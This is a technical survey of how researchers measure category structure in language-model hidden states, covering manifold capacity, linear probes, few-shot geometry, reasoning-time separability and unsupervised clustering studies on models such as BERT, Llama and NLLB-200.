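In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can divide 1,000 points into any two groups, unless the points lie in some special arrangement. It can separate the hidden states of 500 nouns from those of 500 verbs, but it can also divide the same points into two groups chosen by tossing a coin. Separability alone is therefore not evidence of any difference between nouns and verbs. Researchers instead measure how easily a boundary separates the categories, either by calculating manifold capacity or by training a classifier on some of the points and testing it on the rest.

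### How many points a flat boundary can separate

The theory of capacity starts with the perceptron, the simplest artificial neuron. A perceptron multiplies each coordinate of a point by a weight, adds up the products and outputs +1 or −1 depending on the sign of the total. In geometric terms, it is a flat boundary through the origin. There are $2^P$ ways to label $P$ points +1 or −1. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that the number of these labellings a perceptron can reproduce in $N$ dimensions is

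$$C(P,N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k},$$

as long as any $N$ of the points are linearly independent. If there are no more points than dimensions, this equals $2^P$, so the perceptron can reproduce every labelling, including coin tosses. If there are twice as many points as dimensions, it can reproduce exactly half. Four points in a plane, for example, have 16 labellings, and a line through the origin can produce $2 \times (1+3) = 8$ of them. In high dimensions the change is abrupt: with slightly fewer than $2N$ points nearly every labelling is possible, and with slightly more almost none is. The capacity of a perceptron is therefore 2 points per dimension.

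Manifold capacity applies the same idea to categories. Each category is a cloud of points that must all get the same label. One random labelling might put nouns, prepositions and numbers on one side and verbs and adjectives on the other. If a flat boundary separates the two sides for half of the random labellings of $P$ categories in $N$ dimensions, the capacity is $\alpha = P/N$.

A model's hidden states have a fixed width, so researchers find the critical number of dimensions by projecting the points onto a smaller number of random directions and varying that number until boundaries exist for half of the labellings. If 33 parts of speech reach that point at 330 dimensions, their capacity is 33/330, or 0.1. A higher capacity means the categories stay separable in fewer dimensions. A formula from statistical physics predicts capacity without this search, and *Emergence of Separable Manifolds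 in Deep Language Representations* reports that its predictions closely match the search results in BERT.

If every cloud shrank to a single point, the capacity would be 2, as for the perceptron. If the category labels were meaningless, every point would count separately. With $M$ points per category there would be $PM$ points, and since a boundary can separate $2N$ points, the capacity would be $2/M$. The BERT study confirmed this baseline by shuffling the labels. Interpreting a capacity therefore requires knowing the number of points per category. A capacity of 0.04 indicates no structure with 50 points per category, but it is four times the baseline with 200.

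Between these limits, capacity depends on how large the clouds are, how many directions they extend in and where their centroids lie. The simplest case is a set of ball-shaped clouds whose centroids point in unrelated directions. If each ball has $D$ dimensions and its radius is $R$ times the distance from the origin to its centroid, then

$$\alpha \approx \frac{1 + 1/R^2}{D},$$

provided that $D$ is large and $R$ is not much below 1. Balls with $R=1$ and $D=20$ have a capacity of about 0.1. Halving the dimension roughly doubles it, and doubling the radius lowers it to about 0.06. The boundary must clear every point of a ball, and each extra direction gives the ball another way to stick out across it. Correlation between centroids also lowers capacity, because a random labelling often puts two neighbouring clouds on opposite sides.

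In real data, the radius and dimension in this theory describe only the points that limit where the boundary can go, so they can differ from the participation ratio or a TwoNN estimate, which describe the whole cloud of points.

### What a trained classifier measures instead

A linear probe is a flat boundary fitted to hidden states with known labels. Its accuracy on held-out hidden states shows whether the boundary works for new examples. Capacity describes only the points in the sample, so it involves no such test.

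The two measures can disagree because a probe needs only one direction, out of thousands, that separates the categories. Suppose two categories differ slightly but reliably along one direction and vary widely along all the others. A probe with enough training data will find that direction and classify new points almost perfectly. But a random projection keeps only a small part of the difference between the categories, so the capacity is low.

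Probe accuracy also depends on how the researcher fits the probe, including the penalty on large weights, the optimiser, the treatment of unequal class sizes and the split between training and test data, according to *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026). The paper also cites studies in which probes did well on random control tasks. Preprocessing can matter too. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens trained 128 probes on hidden states from four models, using 215 prompts in 16 categories of task, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning. Using the raw hidden states instead of standardised ones produced a ranking that agreed only weakly with the original (rank correlation 0.29). Scaling every hidden state to the same length reduced the correlation to 0.10. Bouwens therefore describes only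 broad trends over early, middle and late layers.

### Words and word classes

*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* was the first study to apply manifold capacity to transformer language models. It covered four 12-layer models (BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and OpenAI's first GPT) and the 6-layer DistilBERT. The categories included words, parts of speech, 61 semantic tags and 18 types of names and values, such as people, places and dates. The researchers drew 50 random occurrences per category and averaged the results over five such draws. Trends were similar across the models.

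Capacity rises with depth at placeholders and falls at visible words, consistent with how the clouds change shape. As successive layers add information about the missing word to the placeholders, the clouds become smaller and lower-dimensional, and their centroids become less correlated. Capacity at placeholders rises by a similar proportion for parts of speech and for words, presumably because knowing that the missing word is a noun helps to predict which noun it is.

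When words are visible, each word's cloud starts out tiny and well separated from the others, then grows as the word's occurrences take on different contexts. Parts of speech are also partly separated at first because many words, such as "the", always belong to the same one. Context also helps to tell parts of speech apart, which offsets some of the separation lost as the word clouds grow. The same reasoning applies to semantic tags, whose capacity fell by only about a tenth as much as that of words. The capacity of names and values hardly changed.

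If this explanation is right, capacity should fall less, or even rise, when a word's part of speech is hard to tell from the word alone. The researchers tested this with 25 words, such as "back", "close" and "set", that each occur as at least three parts of speech. For these words, the capacity of the part-of-speech clouds rose with depth, most strongly in the middle layers. Lexical diversity had a similar effect. Capacity fell a lot from the first layer to the last for classes with few different words, such as determiners and pronouns, but changed little for classes with many, such as nouns and verbs.

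Earlier research with probes found that parts of speech became easier to read from visible words in later layers, which seems to contradict the falling capacity. The study reproduced both trends by changing how much of the data the probe was trained on. Accuracy rose across BERT's layers with 80% of the data and fell with 10%. The study's explanation is that the different uses of one word move apart with depth, while the clouds as a whole become more tangled. Presumably, a probe needs many examples to learn the distinctions within each word.

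Capacity is a poor measure for categories that have a natural order. The study grouped words by their depth in the grammatical tree of the sentence, from 0 to 21, and capacity for these categories fell across layers even at placeholders. This doesn't show that information about depth is lost, because a random labelling can put depths 3 and 5 on one side and depth 4 on the other. Those groups are very hard to separate if the hidden states are arranged in order of depth.

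The researchers also trained BERT further to label parts of speech. Over 50 updates, capacity at visible words rose from 0.09 to 0.24, and the F1 score, which measures classification performance from 0 to 1, rose from 0.04 to 0.87. The two measures had a correlation of 0.93, but across only five checkpoints. After the first update, capacity was already more than twice the baseline of 0.04, but nearly all the model's labels were wrong because its output layer had not yet learned to use the separation between categories.

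### Learning a category from a few examples

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, worked out which geometric properties make it possible to learn a new category from a few examples. Their learner averages $m$ examples of each category into a prototype and assigns a new point to the category with the nearer prototype. They tested it on a trained vision network with pairs of animals and objects that the network had never learned to name. The learner was right 98.6% of the time with five examples of each category and 92.0% with one.

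For new points from category $a$, the theory predicts an error rate of $H(\mathrm{SNR}_a)$, the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds the signal-to-noise ratio. The dominant terms of the ratio are

$$\mathrm{SNR}_a = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\|\Delta x\|^2 + \left(R_b^2/R_a^2 - 1\right)/m}{\sqrt{1/(D_a m) + \|\Delta x\cdot U_b\|^2/m + \|\Delta x\cdot U_a\|^2}}.$$

Here $R_a^2$ is the average squared distance of the points in $a$ from their centroid, and $\Delta x$ is the difference between the two centroids divided by $R_a$. The second term in the numerator is a bias that makes the larger category harder to recognise. $D_a$ is the participation ratio of cloud $a$. The terms with $U_a$ and $U_b$ measure how much each cloud varies along the line between the centroids. The last of these terms doesn't shrink as $m$ grows, because the learner uses only the averages and can't correct for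 the direction in which a cloud is stretched.

Suppose the clouds are equally large, $\|\Delta x\|^2$ is 0.5 and each cloud has 1% of its variance along the line between the centroids. The numerator is half of $\|\Delta x\|^2$, or 0.25. With five examples and a participation ratio of 50, the terms under the root are 0.004, 0.001 and 0.005, so the ratio is 0.25/0.1, or 2.5, and the error is 0.6%. If the participation ratio is 10 instead, the first term grows to 0.02, the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1.55 and the error rises to 6%.

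High dimension helps a prototype learner but makes separation harder in capacity theory, because the two tasks differ. The prototype learner places its boundary by a fixed rule, and its error depends on how far a typical point strays along one line. If the cloud's variance is spread over more directions, less of it tends to fall along that line. In capacity theory, the boundary must classify every point correctly for random groupings of the categories, and whether it can depends on the extreme points. So a high-dimensional category can be easy to learn from five examples and still reduce the number of categories a model can keep apart.

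Schrage, Irie and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models*, applied the few-shot theory to categories of concepts at various layers of Llama-3-8B. They confirmed that the theory also applies to text-embedding-3-large, an OpenAI model that turns texts into vectors. But they found geometric properties and changes across layers that are unique to language models, so numbers from vision can't replace measurements on text.

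Language models can also learn a category from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues studied this in eight models with 1 to 27 billion weights (*Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, 2026). They derived the labels from the models' own hidden states so that the models couldn't rely on familiar categories. They computed the principal directions for a set of sentences about everyday moral situations, chose one direction and labelled each sentence by which side it fell on. The model then saw hundreds of labelled sentences and had to label a new one.

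The models learned categories based on the 1st, 2nd, 4th or 8th principal direction much better than those based on the 32nd, 128th or 512th. When learning succeeded, capacity and the signal-to-noise ratio in the last layer rose as examples accumulated, while radius and dimension fell. Across all conditions, accuracy correlated with capacity at 0.83 and with dimension at −0.87. These correlations are partly built in, because a linear map produces the model's answer from the last layer, so the two categories must be nearly separable there if the answers are correct. The difference between leading and trailing directions is stronger evidence, because the researchers chose the directions before giving the model any examples.

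Xiong and colleagues also compared the models' answers with those of six simple learning rules applied to the same hidden states. The prototype rule best predicted the models' answers, including their mistakes. More flexible linear rules were more accurate than the models, so the hidden states contained category information that the models did not use.

### How prompts rearrange the clouds

A prompt can also describe a task without giving examples. *The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on Llama-3.1-8B and repeated the main experiments on Gemma-2-2B. Another language model wrote 1,000 sentences, each labelled by sentiment (joy, sadness, fear, anger or surprise), topic and intent. The prompt either listed the possible categories or gave 1 to 40 labelled sentences. With only five categories, the change from separable to inseparable is gradual,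 so the capacity is less exact than with dozens of categories.

Listing the categories produced better answers than giving five or fewer examples, but even a couple of examples produced a higher capacity at the last token, meaning that the categories were easier to separate in the hidden states. Kirsanov and colleagues explain this by distinguishing separability from readout alignment, which is how well the model's output layer matches the directions that separate the categories. Capacity doesn't depend on the output layer, which is only one of many possible linear readouts.

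Two further results support this explanation. With five examples, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on which sentences the researchers drew, but capacity hardly changed. (Accuracy can fall below the 20% expected from guessing because any word other than the correct label counts as an error.) The researchers also swapped the labels consistently, for instance writing "Anger" for every joyful sentence. The model could not learn the new names, but capacity was about as high as with the correct labels.

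The prompt also affected hidden states within the test sentence, before the model had to answer. The researchers measured this by averaging the hidden states over the sentence's tokens. Examples raised the capacity in the early and middle layers, but a list of categories barely did. Even examples of a different task helped. Sentences labelled by topic, for instance, made the sentiment categories more separable, though less than sentences labelled by sentiment did. At the last token, this benefit reversed in the final layers, where more examples of one task lowered the capacity for the other two sets of labels. The reversal came from how the clouds lay relative to one another, not from shrinking dimension, which occurred in both cases.

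The researchers also trained soft prompts, short sequences of vectors optimized to make the model perform well. Soft prompts gave higher accuracy than examples but less capacity at the last token. They left the early layers almost unchanged, so their higher accuracy seems to come mostly from better readout alignment.

### Separability during step-by-step reasoning

A model that reasons in writing produces intermediate results and uses them later. Chun, Polo and Chung measured how separable each result was at each point in the text. In their main task, Ministral 3 8B Reasoning evaluated 256 logical expressions, each a tree of 31 operations such as "True and False". The model worked through the operations in a fixed order and format. It got the final answer right 99% of the time, compared with 59% when it had to answer immediately.

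The fixed format let the researchers compare the same moment in all 256 texts. They recorded the hidden states at that moment, chose one operation and divided the states into two clouds by whether its correct result was true or false. To calculate capacity, they multiplied each hidden state $x_i$ by its label $y_i = \pm 1$. A flat boundary through the origin separates the clouds if all the signed points $y_i x_i$ lie on one side of it. The narrower the cone that these points span, the easier this is. The number of dimensions needed is

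$$N^* = \big\langle \|\Pi(t)\|^2 \big\rangle_t,$$

where $\Pi(t)$ is the projection of a random Gaussian vector $t$ onto the cone. A narrow cone gives short projections and a small $N^*$. The capacity is $2/N^*$, and the calculation needs no training data or settings. With 128 points in each cloud, meaningless labels would give an $N^*$ of about 128 and a capacity of about 0.016.

The capacity for an operation's result rose sharply while the model worked on that operation and peaked just before it wrote "True" or "False". It then fell almost to the baseline. When the next operation up the tree required the result, the capacity rose again, to a lower peak. Linear probe accuracy, by contrast, stayed above 90% while the model worked on the next two operations. The rise in capacity began in layers 13 to 15 and then spread through the network.

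The first peak is unsurprising, since the model is about to write the answer and must distinguish "True" from "False". The model also normally writes out the earlier results before combining them, but this does not explain the second peak. The capacity of those results still rose when the researchers instructed the model to write asterisks in place of that line.

The study found that the direction separating true from false for input A is slightly opposed to the one for input B, so the model seems to keep the two inputs apart while it combines them. This is evidence against another possible cause, the correlation between an operation's result and its inputs. If "A and B" is true, for instance, both A and B are true, so separating true results from false ones would also partly separate the true and false values of each input. If that were the cause, the directions for A and B should be similar.

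The same rise and fall appeared in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b. It also appeared on 256 problems written in ordinary prose, where the model had to find facts such as a person's age and income and decide whether the person met a set of criteria. All the models are small or medium-sized, and every task has a fixed tree of steps.

Chun, Polo and Chung conclude that high probe accuracy shows that the model has retained a result, while high capacity shows that the result is ready for use. They suggest that the model clears away old results to make room for new ones. The claim about probe accuracy is well supported. The claim about capacity goes further than the measurements, because capacity averages over random projections, whereas the model's attention steps, like a probe, can be trained to pick out one particular direction. A result with low capacity may therefore still be available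 to the model.

### Boundaries that hold in new conditions

A probe can separate two categories without having found anything they share across situations. Suppose that a model reads sentences expressing fear or joy in English and Spanish, and that the centroids of the four groups lie at these points:

| Group | Arrangement 1 | Arrangement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| English, fear | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
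| English, joy | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Spanish, fear | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Spanish, joy | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |

A flat boundary can separate fear from joy in both arrangements. If we fit the boundary to the English sentences alone, it depends only on the first coordinate. This boundary also classifies the Spanish sentences correctly in the first arrangement, but in the second it labels both Spanish groups as fear, so it gets only half of them right.

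Neuroscientists call the first arrangement an abstract format. In 2020, Bernardi and colleagues measured it in two ways in recordings from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. Cross-condition generalisation is the accuracy of a linear classifier on conditions left out of its training. The parallelism score is the cosine of the angle between the directions that separate the categories in different conditions. This score is 1 in the first arrangement, where joy differs from fear by (1, 0, 0) in both languages, and 0 in the second, where the two directions are perpendicular.

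Language models do not have a constant vector for every concept. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) extracted concept vectors from Llama-3.1 70B while it processed 600 prompts in different formats. The vectors for verbal concepts stayed the same across formats, and adding them could steer the model's behaviour. They found no such vector for the more abstract concepts "previous" and "next", and they link this to language models' difficulty in generalising these concepts.

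Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, applied the neuroscientists' measures to a task with a hidden rule. The model receives one of four nonsense words, such as "baf", and must answer "left" or "right". After each trial, the text shows the correct answer and a reward. Occasionally, without warning, the correct answers for all four words switch. A model that infers the hidden rule then needs only one mistake to get the other three words right, while a model that learns word by word makes a mistake on each.

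The researchers ran 30 sessions with each of 11 Llama and Qwen models, which had between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. They counted a session as showing inference if the model did better than chance on the first new word after its initial mistake. This happened in 16% of sessions. They then measured how well the hidden states separated the two rules and the four words:

| What the classifier distinguishes | Measure | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
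|---|---|---|---|
| Two nonsense words | Ordinary accuracy | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| Two nonsense words | Accuracy under the other rule | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| Two nonsense words | Parallelism score | 0.954 | 0.966 |
| The two rules | Ordinary accuracy | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| The two rules | Accuracy on other words | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| The two rules | Parallelism score | 0.407 | 0.495 |

The model represented the word's identity in an abstract format whether or not it inferred the rule. The rule itself was more abstract in sessions with inference, most clearly in the higher layers, where accuracy on other words was 0.916 with inference and 0.814 without. But larger models inferred the rule far more often (the share of sessions with inference had a correlation of 0.83 with the logarithm of model size), so the comparison may partly reflect differences between large and small models.

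An abstract format was also not enough for inference. Even in sessions without inference, a classifier for the rule generalised across conditions with about 0.90 accuracy just before each new word appeared. As with the examples in Kirsanov and colleagues' prompts, the information was available in a usable form, but the model did not use it.

Zeng and Wang then changed the models to test whether the geometry affects behaviour. Training them on other sequences from the same task raised the share of sessions with inference from 16% to 76%. It also raised cross-condition generalisation for the rule from 0.59 to 0.67, though the training objective had no geometric term. The two improved together, but this does not establish which causes the other.

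In the second experiment, the training objective rewarded parallel directions for the rule, the response and the outcome across conditions, and did not include next-word prediction. The share of sessions with inference rose to 43%. Applying this training only to the higher layers raised accuracy on the first new word by 21 percentage points, compared with a statistically insignificant 5 points for the lower layers. This is the best evidence so far that an abstract format helps a model infer a rule, but it is not conclusive. The objective requires the true rule for every trial, so the training also gives the model information about the rule, and some of the gain may come from that information instead of from the parallel directions.

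## Which clusters appear without labels

Clustering algorithms do not use labels, unlike linear probes and capacity calculations. If the groups they find match nouns and verbs, the difference between nouns and verbs must be among the most prominent features of the point cloud, which is a stronger condition than separability.

*Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (2021), by Xingyu Cai and colleagues, was among the first papers to report such groups in language models. According to Doimo and colleagues, early studies of BERT, GPT-2 and the older network ELMo found that hidden states form isolated clusters and fill a narrow cone instead of pointing in all directions. Cai and colleagues found their clusters with k-means, which needs the number of clusters in advance and tends to find compact, rounded groups. Doimo and colleagues used density-peak clustering, which has neither restriction.

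### Looking for hills in the density

Density-peak clustering treats the density of points as a landscape and gives each hill its own cluster. The version that Doimo and colleagues used has five steps:

1. Estimate the dimension $d$ of the cloud. They used GRIDE with the 16th and 32nd neighbours.
2. Estimate the density at every point. If the $k$-th neighbour of point $i$ is at distance $r_i$, the density is $\rho_i = k/(N V_i)$, where $N$ is the number of points and $V_i$ is the volume of a $d$-dimensional ball of radius $r_i$. They set $k=16$ here too.
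3. Find the peaks. A point is a peak if it is denser than all its $k$ nearest neighbours and is not among the $k$ nearest neighbours of any denser point.
4. Give every other point the label of its nearest neighbour of higher density. Following these links always leads uphill to a peak.
5. Remove hills that could be random bumps. The densest point on the border between two clusters is their saddle, like the pass between two mountains. If a peak is not significantly denser than the saddle, merge the two clusters, and repeat until every remaining peak passes the test.

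The main setting the user chooses is the significance threshold, $Z$. A density estimated from 16 neighbours has a random error of about a quarter, so at the default of $Z=1.6$ a peak must be roughly twice as dense as the saddle between it and a neighbouring peak to count as a separate cluster. In 14 dimensions volume grows as $r^{14}$, so the estimated density at a point doubles if its 16th neighbour is only 5% closer. Small differences in distance therefore determine which peaks count as separate clusters.

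The saddles also show how clusters are related. Two clusters count as similar when a high saddle connects their peaks, and merging the most similar clusters first produces a tree.

### Scoring clusters against known categories

Researchers usually compare clusters with categories by looking at pairs of points. The Rand index is the fraction of pairs on which the two groupings agree, meaning that both put the points together or both keep them apart. This fraction is misleading when there are many categories. With 57 equally large categories and 57 random clusters, the groupings would agree on about 97% of pairs, because both keep nearly all pairs apart.

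The adjusted Rand index corrects for this. If the groupings agree on $A$ of $T$ pairs and random clusters of the same sizes would agree on $E$ pairs on average, the index is

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{A - E}{T - E}.$$

A perfect match scores 1 and random clusters score 0 on average. In the first six-point example, the best k-means solution put (1,0) and (1,2) in one cluster and the other four points in the other. This clustering matches the categories on 6 of the 15 pairs, while chance would give 7.6, so the index is (6 − 7.6)/(15 − 7.6), or −0.22.

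Adjusted mutual information replaces pairs with uncertainty. The mutual information $I$ is the amount by which knowing a point's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its category. Subtracting the value $\langle I \rangle$ expected by chance and rescaling gives

$$\mathrm{AMI} = \frac{I - \langle I\rangle}{\tfrac12\left(H_{\text{clusters}} + H_{\text{categories}}\right) - \langle I\rangle},$$

where each $H$ is the entropy of one grouping. In the six-point example each cluster is half A and half B, so $I$ is zero and the score is −0.24.

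Neither score distinguishes between kinds of error. If an algorithm splits each of 57 equal-sized subjects in two, every cluster contains only one subject, but the adjusted Rand index is 0.66. Merging subjects in pairs would give about the same score. Grouping a physics question with chemistry lowers the score as much as grouping it with law. The scores also compare the clusters with only one set of labels, so clusters that perfectly follow text length would score poorly in a study of subjects. Categories can also score below zero even when a straight line separates them, as in the six-point example.

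### Questions grouped by subject

Doimo and colleagues tested six models on 9,181 questions from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, with at most 200 per subject. Each question has four possible answers, A to D. The models were Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion weights, Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion, and Mistral 7B. Each model answered with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and with one, two or five solved examples (few-shot). The researchers also fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on 1,065 or 1,439 questions until its zero-shot accuracy was similar to its accuracy with five examples.

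With five examples, the last tokens' hidden states formed clusters that closely matched the subjects in the early layers. The appendix lists these clusterings, each from the layer with the best match:

| Model | Correct answers, five examples | Clusters | Adjusted Rand index with subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65% | 77 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79% | 69 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 57 | 0.53 |
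| Llama 2 7B | 46% | 60 | 0.76 |
| Llama 2 13B | 55% | 59 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2 70B | 69% | 56 | 0.80 |

The main text gives higher scores for Llama 3 70B (0.72) and Mistral (0.63). In 75 of Llama 3 8B's 77 clusters, more than 80% of the points came from a single subject.

Without examples, the score stayed below 0.27 in every model. In Llama 3 8B, it formed a low plateau that lasted until layer 13. With five examples, the same model's score rose to a single sharp peak around layer 3 or 4, and about 60% of the points in the early layers were dense enough for a reliable cluster assignment, compared with about 20% in the zero-shot and fine-tuned cases. After layer 16, the number of clusters dropped to between 10 and 20 in all conditions.

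The tree of clusters in Llama 3 8B grouped related subjects, with one branch for medicine and biology, one for philosophy, law and moral disputes, one for mathematics, physics and chemistry, and one for machine learning and computer science. The other models had similar branches. Subject scores were also high on a second set of about 6,700 questions, most of them on science and engineering.

Doimo and colleagues conclude that examples help a model identify the subject earlier and more accurately. A simpler possible explanation is that the last token's hidden state clusters by subject because the prompts share most of their text. The examples apparently came from the same subject as the question, and the pool has exactly five per subject, so every five-example prompt on astronomy would contain the same five astronomy questions in a different order. The scores in the table fit this explanation,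 since Llama 2 7B answers fewer than half the questions correctly but groups them by subject better than Llama 3 70B does. The tree doesn't rule it out, because related subjects also share vocabulary.

Giving every question examples from an unrelated subject would test this, but the study did not include that control. Shared text is probably not the whole explanation, because Kirsanov and colleagues found that examples labelled by topic made sentiment categories easier to separate. Until someone runs the control, the zero-shot scores, which are low, are the safer estimate of how strongly these models group questions by subject.

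### Questions grouped by answer

In the second half of the network, the clusters grouped questions by answer letter instead, most clearly after fine-tuning. Between layers 20 and 30 of the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, four or five large clusters held more than 70% of the questions, and over 90% of the points in those clusters had their cluster's most common answer letter. Fine-tuning also changed these later layers the most. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral, points kept about half of their nearest neighbours after fine-tuning at layer 13, but 30% at layer 17.

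The adjusted Rand index between the clusters and the answers reached about 0.25 in the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, 0.45 in Llama 3 70B and 0.20 in Mistral. The paper describes the reference answers in one place as MMLU's answers and in another as the letters that the model predicted. If they are MMLU's, these scores are close to what clusters that perfectly matched the model's own answers would get. The fine-tuned models are right 65%, 79% and 60% of the time, so such clusters would score 0.28, 0.52 and 0.22 if the mistakes were spread evenly over the other letters.

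With five examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B was just as accurate, but its score for answers stayed below 0.05. One cluster held 70% of the questions in the last layers. The answers must still be largely separable there, because the output layer is linear. Doimo and colleagues explain that points can lie on the correct side of a boundary but so close to it that the density doesn't dip there. In Llama 3 70B, the five-example clusters matched the answers more closely, scoring 0.35 to 0.40 between layers 40 and 77. Doimo and colleagues suggest that few-shot prompting and fine-tuning produce more similar geometry as models become more accurate.

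### Furniture, birds and fruit

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared clusters with categories that psychologists have studied since the 1970s, rather than with school subjects chosen by exam writers. They digitised three classic datasets with 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, birds and clothing. In the original experiments, people had rated how typical each item was of its category. For example, a robin is a typical bird, but a bandage is not typical clothing.

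The study covers more than 40 models with up to 72 billion weights. The researchers put each item into the sentence "This is a {word}." and averaged the hidden states over the item's tokens. They ran k-means at every layer, setting the number of clusters to the number of human categories. In each model's best layer, adjusted mutual information averaged about 0.55, so the clusters clearly resembled the human categories but did not match them exactly. Choosing the best layer raises this average somewhat.

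Larger models did not do better in English. BERT-large, with 340 million weights, reached 0.60, matching or exceeding models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector, also came close to the best layers of modern models. Much of the agreement therefore requires only statistics about which words occur near each other, not context or a deep network. Across OLMo-7B's published training checkpoints, agreement rose from near zero to about 0.45 in roughly the first fifth of training and then improved slowly.

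The scores for the embeddings that enter the first layer are less certain. The main text gives an average of about 0.45, but the appendix lists only 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large and less than 0.15 for nearly all decoders. The same table contains negative values for normalised mutual information, which cannot be negative. Later layers plausibly improve on these embeddings, but the size of the improvement is unclear.

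The models matched human typicality ratings much less well. Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's vector was to the vector of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated these similarities with the ratings. For first-layer embeddings, the correlation was 0.25 to 0.38 in BERT-large, depending on the dataset, and 0.35 to 0.44 in Word2Vec. For most decoders it was below 0.15. A model's clusters can match human categories even when its typicality correlations are low, because clustering depends mainly on the distances between categories, not on how items are arranged within each one.

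Similarity to the category name may be a poor measure of typicality, since people use "bird" and "robin" in different kinds of sentences. The captions of the results tables instead describe the similarity between an item and its category's centroid, so it isn't certain which measure the numbers use. Shani and colleagues also report that typicality correlations are systematically weaker in the layers with the best clusters. In their table for the largest dataset (552 items), the correlation in those layers is lower for 15 models, but higher for 13 and unchanged for two.

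Their broadest claim is that language models compress concepts more aggressively than people do. They score a grouping by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta \cdot \text{distortion},$$

where $I(X;C)$ is the information that the cluster gives about which item it is, and distortion is the average squared distance from an item to the centroid of its cluster. With $\beta=1$, the k-means clusters scored lower than the human categories, which counts as more efficient. But k-means works by minimising distortion. Human categories have no coordinates of their own, so their distortion presumably comes from the same model's vectors, and k-means would beat almost any other grouping on that term. The comparison says little about how people organise concepts.

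### The same concept in 135 languages

If a cluster reflects meaning and not wording, it should include words from different languages. Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, tested this in the encoder of NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta, using the version with 600 million weights and 12 encoder layers. The inputs were 101 basic concepts, such as "water", "dog" and "night", each in 135 languages. Mathewson used the known concepts to measure how the words were grouped and did not run a clustering algorithm.

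Suppose "dog" and "water" lie at (0,0) and (1,0) in one language and at (0,5) and (1,5) in another. K-means with two clusters groups these points by language instead of by concept. If we first subtract each language's average from its words, "dog" lands on the same point in both languages, as does "water", and k-means groups the points by concept.

Mathewson applied this idea to the hidden states by splitting each vector into four parts:

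$$e_{c,\ell} = \bar e + \mu_c + s_\ell + \epsilon_{c,\ell}.$$

Here $\bar e$ is the overall average, $\mu_c$ depends only on the concept, $s_\ell$ depends only on the language, and $\epsilon_{c,\ell}$ is the remainder. He also divided the average distance between concept centroids by the average distance between translations of the same concept. The words appeared either alone or in the English sentence "I saw a {word} near the river."

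| Measurement in the last encoder layer | Word alone | Word in an English sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Variance due to the concept | 44.7% | 64.4% |
| Variance due to the language | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| Remaining variance | 29.6% | 31.8% |
| Distance ratio | 1.15 | 2.25 |
| Distance ratio after subtracting each language's average | 2.46 | 2.69 |

Shuffling the concept labels within each language gives a ratio of 1.01 for the centred vectors, so the centred words group by concept far more than they would by chance. Shared spelling does not explain this grouping, because when Mathewson compared only languages with different scripts, the ratio for words alone was slightly higher, at 2.60.

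In a subset of 39 languages, the average cosine similarity between translations of a concept rose gradually from 0.35 after the first encoder layer to 0.86 after the eleventh, then fell to 0.80 after the last. Over the second half of this rise, different concepts hardly moved apart, while the translations of each concept moved 43% closer together.

Some concepts converged much more than others. After Mathewson removed the three directions with the most variance, the average similarity between translations was 0.91 for "night" and 0.12 for "louse". Words for people had the highest average of any group (0.77), and pronouns and similar words had the lowest (0.45). He attributes the low average partly to the different distinctions that languages make in their pronouns.

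These results are good evidence for shared concepts in NLLB-200. They are weaker evidence for other language models, because a translation model learns to produce the same meaning in many languages, and a shared arrangement of concepts helps it do that.

### Clusters of learned features

The points in a cloud need not be hidden states. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, clustered features found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

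$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i.$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and $f_i$ is its strength in the current hidden state. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the number of nonzero strengths. Li and colleagues used an autoencoder for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. Its dictionary has about 16,000 features, of which an average of 41 are active at each token. Many features become active in recognisable contexts, such as computer code.

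Each point in this study is one of the directions $d_i$, so a cluster is a set of features rather than texts. Li and colleagues asked whether features that are active in the same documents also point in similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and counted how often each pair of features was active within the same block of 256 tokens. An algorithm then used only these counts to divide the features into groups, which they call lobes by analogy with the brain.

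The lobes group features by type of document more than by any single concept. With two lobes, one contained features for code and mathematics and the other features for English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for dialogue and short messages and one mostly for scientific papers.

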